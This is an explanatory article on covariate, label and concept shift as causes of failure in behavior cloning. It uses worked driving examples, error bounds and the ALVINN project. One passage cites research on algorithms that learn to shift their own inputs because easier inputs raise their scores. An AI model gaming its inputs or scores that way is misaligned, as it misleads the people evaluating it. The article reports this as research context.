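# Covariate Shift and Label Shift as Explanations for Failure in Imitation Learning

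## What are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert, usually a person, performing it. One of its earliest successes was ALVINN, a driving project at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to map camera images to driving actions, and how the system drove itself across North America.

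The simplest method treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem, in which a model learns to predict what the expert did (the correct answer) from what the expert saw (the input). Such a model may predict the expert's decisions almost perfectly on recordings held out of training, and then fail when it acts on its own. The task and the model are the same, but the model's own actions now determine which situations come up next, and the expert may never have been in those situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for robots in general, whose actions shape the sensor data on which their later decisions depend.

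Statisticians use the term *dataset shift* for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The change may be in the inputs (covariate shift), in how often each right answer occurs (label shift), or in the right answer to a given input (concept shift). Different fixes suit different kinds of shift, so it matters exactly what each one assumes.

### States, policies and two error rates

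A *state* is the situation a decision-maker faces at one moment. For a driver, it is the position and heading of the car and whatever else is on the road. An *action* is what the decision-maker does in that state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Decisions come in episodes, and the number of decisions in one episode is the *horizon*, T. The *expert* is the policy that produced the demonstrations, and the *learner* is the policy that imitates it.

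A policy also determines how often each state comes up. Its *state distribution* d is an average over the episode:

d(s) = (1/T) × [Pr(s₁ = s) + Pr(s₂ = s) + … + Pr(s_T = s)],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that occur when that policy acts. Two drivers on the same road have different state distributions if they steer differently.

*Behavior cloning*, a name that Osa and colleagues credit to Bain and Sammut, means training a policy, called the cloned policy, by supervised learning on the expert's recorded states and actions. The correct answer in each state is the *expert label*, the action the expert would take there, regardless of what the learner does. A learner that turns left far too often has changed the frequency of its own actions, which is different from the frequency of expert labels.

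Now let e(s) be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert label in state s. There are two natural ways to average it:

held-out error = sum over s of d_expert(s) × e(s)

on-policy error = sum over s of d_learner(s) × e(s)

A test on unseen recordings of the expert estimates the held-out error. The on-policy error is the rate of disagreement on the states the learner itself visits. It can't be estimated from the recordings alone, because nobody asked the expert what to do in those states. The per-state errors e(s) are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. Suppose the learner always gets one state wrong, such as the car being well out of its lane. If that state makes up one in a thousand of the expert's states and a third of the learner's, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the held-out error and about 33 to the on-policy error.

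### One joint distribution, two factorisations

Write x for an input and y for its label. In behavior cloning x is the state and y is the expert label; in a clinic x might be a symptom and y a disease. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and one can always split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

The split on the left corresponds to drawing an input and then its label, and the split on the right to drawing a label and then an input that goes with it. Both splits hold for any data. The definitions of shift add the substantive claim that one of the factors stays the same between training and use. Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the data in use.

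**Covariate shift** means that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given an input does not: Q(x, y) = Q(x) P(y|x). "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. The term "covariate shift" goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which dealt with settings such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the general population. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking habits. If a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, the risk for a person with given habits should stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how much other people smoke (Storkey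 sets passive smoking aside).

**Label shift** means that the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs given each label does not: Q(x, y) = Q(y) P(x|y). Storkey calls it prior probability shift, and others call it target shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of patients in its data have the disease. In January the same detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but its effect on a chest X-ray has not changed.

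The idea is much older than the machine-learning literature on it. Tasche (2023) dates the estimation of class frequencies under this assumption to Gart and Buck in 1966, if not earlier. Lipton and colleagues had called the problem under-explored, and later added a note that they had learned of their estimator's precursors in epidemiology only after submitting the paper.

**Concept shift** means that the distribution of labels for a given input changes, so Q(y|x) differs from P(y|x) for at least some inputs. For example, a driver who goes from Britain to France meets roundabouts of the same shape but has to go round them the other way. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, describe a special case that they call concept drift. The output is a function of the input, plus random noise, and the function changes while the distributions of the noise and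 the inputs stay the same.

Concept shift can also come from a change in measurement. In what Storkey calls domain shift, the label depends on some underlying quantity in the same way as before, but the instrument that reports the quantity changes. For example, a reading of 40 on a clinical thermometer means a high fever in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so the right response to that reading changes with the scale. This counts as concept shift if the input is taken to be the reading, but not if it is taken to be the underlying temperature.

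### Why a change in the frequencies settles nothing

Label shift means that the label frequencies have changed while P(x|y) has stayed the same. A change in label frequencies is therefore not enough to establish label shift, though it is easy to assume so when a policy has begun to behave oddly. Covariate shift usually changes the label frequencies too, because a label's overall frequency is its frequency given each input, averaged over the distribution of inputs, which has changed. By the same arithmetic, label shift usually changes the distribution of inputs.

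The following figures are invented. Suppose that a smoking ban cuts the share of smokers from 30% to 15%, and that 2% of smokers and 0.2% of non-smokers develop lung cancer within five years. In the clinic example, suppose that the true rate of pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, and that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of patients without it.

| | Smoking ban (covariate shift) | Pneumonia outbreak (label shift) |
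|---|---|---|
| Inputs | smokers: 30% → 15% | coughers: 10.1% → 14% |
| Labels | cancer: 0.74% → 0.47% | pneumonia: 0.1% → 5% |
| Label given input | cancer among smokers: 2% → 2% | pneumonia among coughers: 0.9% → 32% |
| Input given label | smokers among cancer cases: 81% → 64% | coughers among pneumonia cases: 90% → 90% |

The top two rows change in both columns, so only the conditional rows show which column is which. Schölkopf and colleagues face the same difficulty with a problem like the smoking one, where the input causes the label, if an analyst knows only that the label frequencies have changed. They list the assumption needed for a solution in their other cases, but their entry for this one is "not clear". The analyst first has to work out whether the inputs or the mechanism changed.

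The pneumonia column also exposes an awkwardness in the definitions. The chance that a cougher has pneumonia went from under 1% to nearly a third, so P(y|x) has changed, and by the letter of the definition the outbreak is a concept shift too. What label shift adds is a restriction on how P(y|x) may change: the whole change has to come from the new base rate. That restriction is worth having, because it makes the damage repairable by Bayes' rule. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, a paper of 2002, state the assumption explicitly: the distribution of measurements within each class stays the same, and only the proportions of the classes change. Their motivating case is a study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so that a model learns from data in which half of everybody is ill. From the assumption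 they derive the correction

Q(y|x) = [Q(y)/P(y)] × P(y|x) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all labels).

For the coughing patient, the probability of pneumonia gets a weight of 0.05/0.001 = 50, and the probability of no pneumonia gets a weight of 0.95/0.999, about 0.95. This raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.9% to 32%, as in the table, without retraining the model. An analyst who does not know the new base rate can estimate it from unlabeled data, again relying on the assumption. If the outbreak were of a new strain that produced less coughing, the formula would still give a probability, but it would be wrong.

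### What covariate shift leaves alone

Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each input stays the same. Storkey argues that the shift needs no correction if the model class contains the true relationship between input and label, because the best prediction for a given input does not depend on how often that input occurs. Statisticians call such a relationship *realizable*, and call the model class *misspecified* when it is too simple to represent the relationship.

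Shimodaira's paper recommends correcting for covariate shift when the model is misspecified, as when a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve. No line fits everywhere, so the best line depends on where the points lie, and one that suits the training inputs may be far off at the inputs met in use. The paper weights each training example by the *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more common that input is in use than in training. This weight is optimal in large samples. Storkey sees the benefit as computational, because the weighted line is a local approximation that fits well in the region where it will be used, while a richer model would have fitted both regions at once.

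He may well be right about models with plenty of data, but a second problem remains when data are limited. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a learned rule may not carry over even when P(y|x) is fixed, because learning from finite data tends to produce simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are dense but may fit badly where they are sparse. A cloned policy has much the same problem, since its training data contain few examples of the states that a competent expert avoids.

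If an input occurs in use but never in training, the density ratio is infinite and no weighting can help. We can still call P(y|x) "unchanged" for that input, in the sense that the expert would have had an answer, but the training data don't contain that answer. One reason someone might wish label shift were the right description is that it requires less coverage. Lipton and colleagues require only that every label that occurs in use also occurs in training. This is easy to satisfy with five possible actions and a thousand hours of driving, while covering every state may be infeasible.

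### When both assumptions hold

Covariate shift and label shift are not exclusive. Suppose both hold for the same change, and write r(x) = Q(x)/P(x) for the density ratio of an input and w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) for the corresponding ratio of a label. Covariate shift gives Q(x, y) = r(x) P(x, y). Label shift gives Q(x, y) = w(y) P(x, y). Hence

r(x) = w(y) for every pair (x, y) that occurs in training.

For both assumptions to hold, each input must become more or less common by exactly the same factor as every label it can have. In the pneumonia example, all four combinations of cough and disease occur, so every input and label must change by the same factor. Since probabilities sum to one, that factor must be 1, which means nothing has changed.

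The opposite extreme is a vending machine with two buttons, A for cola and B for water. If customers switch from cola to water, each button still releases the same drink, so this is covariate shift. Each drink also still comes from the same button, so it is label shift too. When each label belongs to exactly one input, P(x|y) cannot vary, so any covariate shift is also a label shift.

Suppose a third button, C, also releases water, and the shares of presses on A, B and C go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Each button still gives the same drink, so covariate shift holds. But among the customers who got water, the share who pressed B rises from 75% to 83%, so P(x|y) has changed and label shift fails. Label shift would have held only if the shares of B and C had grown by the same factor.

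The vending machine resembles an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Each input has one right label, though many inputs may share a label. Under that condition, label shift is a special case of covariate shift in which all the states that share an expert label change in frequency by the same factor. This is a strong assumption for a driver, because "steer left" is the right answer in many states, some routine and some dangerous.

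### The causal rule of thumb

The choice between the assumptions depends on the conditional distributions, but labels from the new setting are often missing, so people usually choose on causal grounds. As a rule of thumb, covariate shift is a natural assumption when inputs cause labels, and label shift is when labels cause inputs. Storkey tied each kind of shift to a causal model in 2009, and Schölkopf and colleagues turned the connection into a general argument.

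Their argument starts from a cause C and an effect E with no *confounder* (an unobserved variable that influences both). The *mechanism*, P(E|C), is how the cause produces the effect. They assume that the mechanism carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in P(C) gives no reason to expect a change in P(E|C). For example, the basic machinery that splices genetic sequences may be much the same in different species, although the sequences differ. If the input is the cause, the stable factor is P(y|x), and a change in the inputs is covariate shift. If the label is the cause, the stable factor is P(x|y). A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so a program that reads handwriting infers a cause from its effect. If sevens become more common, label shift is the natural assumption.

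*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* describes prediction from effect to cause as ubiquitous in machine learning, though it may seem unnatural. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes of that work that many classifiers turned out to predict causes from effects. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) concludes that one should expect P(y|x) to be invariant only in the causal direction.

The 2012 paper proves no theorems, and its empirical support for the rule is indirect. If inputs cause labels and the mechanism is independent of the inputs, then extra inputs without labels should not help a model learn P(y|x), whereas they may help when labels cause inputs. A re-analysis of results from three earlier studies was consistent with this prediction. That is evidence for the independence assumption, but it doesn't directly test what stays fixed when data shift. *Semi-Generative Modelling*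 (2018) describes covariate shift as an untestable assumption with causal content of its own. That seems fair when nobody can collect labels from the new setting, but with those labels the assumption can be tested.

The causal direction can also be unclear. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recommends the covariate shift assumption where x is believed to cause y, and illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. By the reasoning about handwriting, however, the animal causes the picture, so y causes x. The example still fits the assumption if the label is an annotator's judgment, because the annotator looks at the picture before deciding. Both readings are sensible, and they differ over whether the label records the animal itself or the annotator's judgment.

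In imitation learning, the expert observes a state and then chooses an action, which becomes the label. Within a single decision, the state therefore causes the label, and the rule of thumb favors covariate shift. The problem is peculiar because actions also affect states, but they affect only later states, so the expert's label for a state does not cause that state. For example, turning the wheel now changes where the car will be a moment later.

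## Which shift occurs when a cloned policy acts?

The causal rule of thumb only gives a reason to expect covariate shift. In a small enough problem, we can calculate how often each state and each expert label occurs, first when the expert acts and then when the learner acts, and see which factor has changed. The driving problem below is invented and has only three states.

### A road with three states

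A car is in the centre of its lane, in slight drift or in far drift. The expert goes straight in the centre and steers back in both drift states. After a correct action the car usually stays in the same state, but it sometimes moves, with these probabilities per decision:

- centre to slight drift: 0.01
- slight drift to centre: 0.1
- slight drift to far drift: 0.01
- far drift to slight drift: 0.04

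A wrong action always moves the car from the centre to slight drift, or from slight drift to far drift. If the car is already in far drift, a wrong action leaves it there, as if a barrier blocked it.

The learner picks the wrong action 1% of the time in the centre, 5% in slight drift and 50% in far drift. This pattern is plausible because the expert makes 40 decisions in the centre for every one in far drift, so the recordings contain few examples of far drift to learn from.

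The car can only move between neighboring states, so in the long run it must cross each boundary equally often in both directions. For the expert this means

d(centre) × 0.01 = d(slight) × 0.1

d(slight) × 0.01 = d(far) × 0.04.

Slight drift is therefore a tenth as common as the centre, and far drift is a quarter as common as slight drift. Since the shares add up to one, they are 88.9% for the centre, 8.9% for slight drift and 2.2% for far drift.

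The learner's probabilities mix right and wrong actions:

- centre to slight drift: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199
- slight drift to centre: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095
- slight drift to far drift: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595
- far drift to slight drift: 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02

Under the same balance, slight drift is now 0.209 times as common as the centre, and far drift is almost three times as common as slight drift.

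| State | Expert label | Learner's error | Expert's share | Learner's share | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | go straight | 1% | 88.9% | 54.6% | 0.61 |
| Slight drift | steer back | 5% | 8.9% | 11.4% | 1.29 |
| Far drift | steer back | 50% | 2.2% | 34.0% | 15.3 |

These are long-run shares, and the average over an episode that starts in the centre comes close to them after a few thousand decisions. Weighting the learner's errors by each column of shares gives

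held-out error = 0.889 × 0.01 + 0.089 × 0.05 + 0.022 × 0.5 = 2.4%

on-policy error = 0.546 × 0.01 + 0.114 × 0.05 + 0.340 × 0.5 = 18.1%.

Far drift accounts for 17 of the 18.1 points, although it hardly occurs in the recordings.

A change in the state shares does not raise the error rate by itself. If the learner erred in 2.4% of decisions in every state, its shares would still move, to about 60%, 21% and 19%, but its on-policy error would stay at 2.4%, because the shares don't affect the average when every state has the same error rate. In the example, the error rises because the learner spends more of its time in states where its error rate is higher.

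Gaps between test scores and performance also occur on real robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an earlier study, robomimic, in which researchers compared versions of a policy saved at different stages of training. The version with the lowest loss on held-out data could do 50 to 100% worse on the robot than the best version. We would expect this if the learner's states differ from the expert's, but it doesn't prove that they do, because held-out loss can also be a poor measure of whether an action was good enough.

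### Which factor changed?

In both columns of the example, the expert label is "go straight" in the centre and "steer back" in the two drift states. The expert is a fixed rule that the learner's driving doesn't alter, so there is no concept shift. The joint distribution changes only because the state shares change, which is covariate shift.

The frequency of the expert labels has changed too. "Steer back" is the right action in 11% of the expert's states and 45% of the learner's, so a rare answer has become common, as it did at the hospital in January. But label shift also requires the mix of states behind each label to stay the same, and here it changes. Far drift makes up 20% of the "steer back" cases in the recordings and 75% when the learner drives.

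The density ratios lead to the same conclusion. "Steer back" has become 4.1 times as common, so under label shift each drift state would also have become 4.1 times as common. Instead, slight drift has become 1.29 times as common and far drift 15.3 times. The difference matters because the learner handles slight drift well and far drift badly, and the overall frequency of "steer back" combines the two.

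### Why the label does not cause the state

An example with three invented states can't show which shift occurs in imitation learning in general, but the reason for its result applies generally. An action changes only later states, so the expert label for a state can't have caused the car to be in that state.

Lipton and colleagues could assume label shift in diagnosis because a disease causes its symptoms. In driving, the expert label "steer back" does not cause the car to leave its lane. When the learner drives, it does not carry out the expert label unless it happens to choose the same action, so the label itself has no effect on anything.

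Behavior cloning pairs each state with the action the expert took in it, and that action is the label. The expert's actions also shape the expert's later states, so one might object that the labels affect the states. But this effect is on the state after the action, not the state paired with it. The link from one state to the next has not changed either. In the example, the two drives differ only in who chooses the actions, and a given action in a given state leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, whoever chose it.

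Schölkopf and colleagues find their independence assumption plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". An expert's rule is like that if it prescribes the same response to far drift whether a gust of wind or a bad decision caused it. For a human expert, this holds only as far as the recorded state includes everything the expert reacts to. If it omits something, the right action for the same observation can change, which is concept shift.

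People who work on imitation learning often use the term "covariate shift" more loosely. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, applies it to the mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, without a separate condition on the labels. The causes he lists include a model too limited to copy the expert, too few demonstrations and random variation in the environment, all of which fit the strict definition. He also lists noisy sensors that show only part of the situation, a case where the condition on the labels would need checking.

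### The expert's label and the learner's action

When the learner drives, the log records its states and its own actions but no expert labels, and it is easy to mistake the logged actions for them.

In the driving example, the learner steers in 1% of its centre states, 95% of its slight-drift states and 50% of its far-drift states, or 28% of all its decisions. Steering back is correct in 45% of them, so the 28% reflects the learner's mistakes as well as the states it visits. The expert steers in 11% of its own decisions, and an analyst who treats the learner's actions as labels might conclude that the "steer" label has become more common and diagnose label shift. The learner also fails to steer in half of its far-drift states, where the expert always steers, and the analyst might mistake this error rate for concept shift.

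To find out which shift has occurred, the analyst has to pair the learner's states with the actions the expert would have taken there. Santana describes a training method that collects such pairs by having the expert label the states the learner visited. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, measure failure in the same terms, as the expected number of decisions in an episode at which the learner's action differs from the expert's. That number is T times the on-policy error. In the driving example it is about 181 in a thousand decisions, compared with the 24 estimated from the held-out error.

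### The braking loop

Many policies take their own previous action as an input, which the three-state example leaves out. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A human driver may consider the timing of the light, pedestrians and their own previous action. When the driver is braking in the recordings, they were almost always braking a moment earlier, so a learner can predict braking very well from the previous action alone. Once the car brakes by mistake on the road, that braking becomes part of its next input and makes it brake again.

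In a hypothetical recorded drive of 1,000 decisions, the expert switches between throttle and brake ten times. A policy that always repeats the previous action disagrees with the expert at those ten switches, so its held-out error is only 1%. But that test gives the policy the expert's previous action. On the road, the policy receives its own previous action, so it never switches, and if it starts with the brake on, the car never moves.

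The input here is a pair, the view of the road and the previous action. In the recordings, "clear road, was braking" occurs only when the expert releases the brake, and its label is "throttle". The stuck learner meets this pair at every decision, and the expert label is still "throttle", so this is also covariate shift. Mistaking the learner's actions for labels would be especially misleading here. Because the log contains only braking, "brake" would seem to have become the more common label, when the correct label at each of those decisions is "throttle".

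Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift. In their account a past action can reach the next decision indirectly, by changing the state of the world, or directly, when the policy takes it as an input. The driving example has only the indirect route, and the yellow light has both. They don't recommend simply removing the previous action, because a policy often needs it in order to act smoothly. (Other researchers read the braking loop as a mistake about what causes the expert's actions.)

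*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) measures a closely related failure, which it calls the inertia problem, by counting the episodes that end because the controller stopped and never moved again. Among models that were not pre-trained on a large image collection, the problem became more prominent with more training data, even though overall results improved a little. This is probably because the extra recordings contained many more stopped cars that stayed stopped, but few of the situations in which a learner gets stuck.

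The loop can also keep a car moving when it should stop. In an example from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), the expert brakes as soon as a pedestrian comes into view, but a policy that copies its previous action brakes late or not at all. The paper distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on held-out data, because the copying policy has low loss on both.

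### A shift the policy causes itself

Weather can also change the inputs. A policy trained in summer receives different camera images when snow covers the roads in winter. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, contrast snow, which would have fallen without the algorithm, with auto-induced shift, which the algorithm's own behavior causes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the term "policy-induced distribution shift" and gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to views the robot never saw in training.

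The cause of a shift doesn't determine what kind of shift it is. Krueger and colleagues consider a news site whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. They class this as covariate shift because it changes who the readers are. If the articles change what a given reader wants to read, it is concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender that finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and those in sneakers tend to default, and starts to grant loans on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords. The lender caused this shift, but it is not covariate shift, because the chance of repayment given Oxfords has fallen. Showing that a cloned policy's shift is covariate therefore requires showing that the expert's label for a given state stays the same, not just that the policy caused the shift.

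Krueger and colleagues focus mainly on algorithms that learn to change their inputs because easier inputs improve their scores. A cloned policy shifts its inputs as a side effect of its mistakes. Ordinary behavior cloning gives it no incentive to do so, because training uses fixed recordings and the training score doesn't depend on where the policy would take the car.

The cause of the shift still matters in practice. An engineer who expects snow can collect winter images before the policy drives. But the learner's far-drift states depend on which policy is driving, and a new policy visits states in different proportions. Spencer and colleagues describe this as a chicken-or-egg problem, because correcting for covariate shift normally requires samples of the inputs met in use, and here the policy being trained produces those inputs.

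This dependence multiplies improvements in recovery as well as mistakes, as the driving example shows. If better training cut the learner's far-drift error from 50% to 10% and its state shares stayed fixed, the on-policy error would fall from 18.1% to 4.5%. It would actually fall to 3.5%, because a learner that recovers more often also spends less time in far drift, 22% of its decisions instead of 34%.

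### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Spencer and colleagues trace the first observation of feedback-driven covariate shift in imitation learning to the ALVINN driving project. In the 1989 paper *ALVINN*, Dean Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, which showed the road from many positions and angles. Training on a human driver came later. On new simulated images the network came close to the correct steering direction about 90% of the time, and it drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Because a program generated the images, Pomerleau could choose how often the van appeared off-centre without a driver having to steer it there.

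He hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network learns from a human driver. Pomerleau explains that a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover from misalignment. He therefore used software to create the missing states, shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be off-centre. The software also adjusted the steering direction for each image to account for the shift.

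This procedure fits the diagnosis of covariate shift because it adds inputs that the driver's recordings lack and labels each one with the answer a competent driver would give. The recordings may contain plenty of left turns, but they come from left-hand bends. A van that has strayed to the right on a straight road also needs to steer left, and the image is quite different. The network could not learn what that image looks like from how often "steer left" is correct.

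Pomerleau also noticed a problem unrelated to the learner's mistakes. On a long straight stretch, the network would see so many similar images that it would forget how to handle curves and learn always to go straight. He therefore kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time: the ten with the lowest error and five others picked at random.

With both measures, about five minutes of human driving at roughly 4 miles per hour was enough to train the network to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not seen. The paper reports no run without the shifted images, so it doesn't measure how much they contributed to this success.

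## How much harm can a change in the states do?

In the driving example, the learner's error rate rose from 2.4% on the expert's states to 18.1% on its own states. Those figures depend on invented probabilities, and another road could have produced a much smaller or larger gap. The largest possible gap depends on what else is known about the learner, the expert and the road, and it is very large if only the held-out error is known.

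### From one mistake to T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical bound, which grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for any task in which each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. The cost might be 1 for each disagreement with the expert, or 1 for each moment off the road. Write J for the expected total cost of an episode and ε for the held-out error, the learner's rate of disagreement on the expert's states. Then

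J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

To see why, suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and that the expert and the learner start the same episode and face the same random events, so that every gust of wind hits both cars alike. The two cars stay in the same state as long as the learner picks the expert's actions. The learner's first mistake therefore happens in a state that the expert also reaches, where the held-out error applies. The chances of a mistake at each of the T decisions add up to Tε, so the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining decision, and at most T remain. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

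Suppose an episode lasts T = 100 steps and the held-out error is ε = 0.001. From the held-out error alone, we would expect Tε = 0.1 mistakes per episode, or one in every ten episodes. The bound allows an average of T²ε = 10 mistakes per episode, which could mean that the learner performs perfectly in nine episodes out of ten and makes a mistake at every step of the tenth.

The full T²ε requires the mistakes to come early. A first mistake at decision t can affect only T − t + 1 decisions, including the mistaken one. If the learner's mistakes on the expert's states are spread evenly over the episode, the same argument gives ε × (T + … + 2 + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2, which is about 5 instead of 10, but still about fifty times Tε.

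The argument holds for any kind of model, trained in any way. Its only assumption about the dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new states) is that they are the same as in the recordings. If the traffic rules had changed since the recordings, the learner could be wrong in states the expert visits all the time, and the held-out error would no longer limit the chance of a first mistake. So T²ε limits the harm from a shift caused by the learner's own mistakes, but not from outside changes.

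The paper by Spencer and colleagues defines ε in this theorem as the error on the learner's states, which must be a misprint. Under that definition, the expected number of disagreements on the learner's states would be exactly Tε, with no square, and the theorem would be of no interest. In the 2011 statement, the average is over the expert's states.

### A problem that attains the bound

Such a pessimistic argument generally overstates the danger, but some problems really are this bad. The lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) give an example with three states. Each episode begins in a start state, where one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1 per decision, and the other two give none. The expert goes to the good state and stays there, so it never sees the bad one.

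The learner takes the wrong action at the start with probability Tε. It acts correctly in the good state, but in the bad state it takes an action that keeps it there, which the expert would not take. Only the first of the T decisions on the expert's path can go wrong, so the held-out error is Tε/T = ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes a mistake at the start of one episode in ten and earns nothing in that episode. The expert earns 99 per episode and the learner earns 89.1 on average, a loss of 9.9. In the bad episodes the learner disagrees with the expert on all 100 decisions, so the expected number of disagreements per episode is exactly 10, or T²ε.

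The learner reaches a bad state that the expert never visits, which is covariate shift with an infinite density ratio. Testing on the expert's recordings, however many there are, would not reveal the learner's mistake in that state.

Ross and colleagues mention an older example, by Kääriäinen in 2006, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item, and in use it sees its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

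T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 4.7 for the same T and ε. This is the number one gets if every item is a yes or a no and each slip reverses all later answers until another slip reverses them back. The braking loop carries a mistake forward in much the same way.

### What a single mistake costs

The worst case assumes that one mistake ruins the rest of the episode. On most roads a driver who drifts can steer back. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε′ is the on-policy error, then

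J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′.

The proof uses episodes in which the learner makes the first few decisions and the expert makes the rest. Giving the learner one more decision changes the total only if the learner disagrees with the expert on that decision. Doing this T times turns the expert's episode into the learner's, and each mistake adds at most u to the total.

When the cost simply counts disagreements, u is 1, because an expert who has taken over never disagrees with itself. If a mistake can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns. In between, u stays small if the expert can get back to its usual states within a few decisions. (The bound uses the on-policy error, which is why training on the learner's own states, as the DAgger method does, can guarantee linear growth when u is small.)

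In the driving example, suppose each decision has a loss of 1 whenever the car is outside the centre of its lane. The table gives the long-run figures per 1,000 decisions by the learner.

| State | Mistakes | Extra off-centre decisions per mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5.5 | 11.0 | 60 |
| Slight drift | 5.7 | 23.1 | 132 |
| Far drift | 170 | 0.9 | 151 |

The totals add up to 343, the difference between the learner's 454 off-centre decisions and the expert's 111. Far drift accounts for 94% of the mistakes but only 44% of the harm. A mistake in slight drift does more harm because it sends the car into far drift, from which even the expert takes a long time to return. A mistake in far drift only prolongs that return. An engineer who counted mistakes would concentrate on far drift and might overlook the few mistakes in slight drift that put the car there.

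The bound is too loose to be useful here. With u = 23.1 and 181 mistakes, uTε′ allows about 4,200 extra off-centre decisions when there are only 1,000 decisions in total, because it treats every mistake as being as harmful as the worst one.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T in the classical bound as an effective horizon, roughly how long the effects of one mistake last. In the driving example, the expert takes 12.5 decisions on average to return to the centre from slight drift, and the learner takes 42. Over an episode of 10,000 decisions, a mistake at the beginning does not affect the end, and the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode. Quadratic growth is limited to tasks where the effects of a mistake last as long as the task.

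### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues use these ideas to sort imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited recordings, so any remaining error comes from the learner's model class or from gaps in the states the expert visits.

In the easy regime, the expert is realizable, meaning that some policy in the learner's class matches it exactly. With enough data, the learner's error on the expert's states goes to zero, and so does T²ε. For this case, they advise collecting as much data as possible and using a sufficiently broad model class.

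In the hard regime, the policy class is misspecified, so some error is unavoidable. The learner also reaches states that the expert never visits, which makes the density ratio infinite. In the worst case, the total loss grows as T²ε unless the expert can provide more labels.

The middle case, which they call the Goldilocks regime, also has a misspecified class, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits. The density ratio then has a finite maximum C, and

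J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + the smaller of TCuε and T²ε.

The first term follows from the bound in the previous section. Each state's weight in the on-policy error is at most C times its weight in the held-out error, so ε′ is at most Cε. Replacing ε′ with Cε in uTε′ gives TCuε.

For the driving example, C is 15.3, the ratio for far drift. With disagreements as the cost, u is 1, so the bound on the error rate is 15.3 × 2.4%, or 37% per decision. This is about twice the actual rate of 18.1% because the bound applies the far-drift ratio to all of the learner's mistakes, although less than half of the held-out error arises in far drift. The bound is still far more useful than T²ε, which gives a limit of more than 24,000 mistakes for an episode of 1,000 decisions.

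Strictly speaking, the driving example belongs in the easy regime. The expert's rule is trivial to represent and all three states occur in the recordings, so with unlimited data the learner would get every state right. The example behaves like a Goldilocks problem because its data are limited. This is probably common in practice, and it makes it hard to tell which regime a real problem is in, because a high error in rare states may mean either that the model is too simple or that it has seen too few examples.

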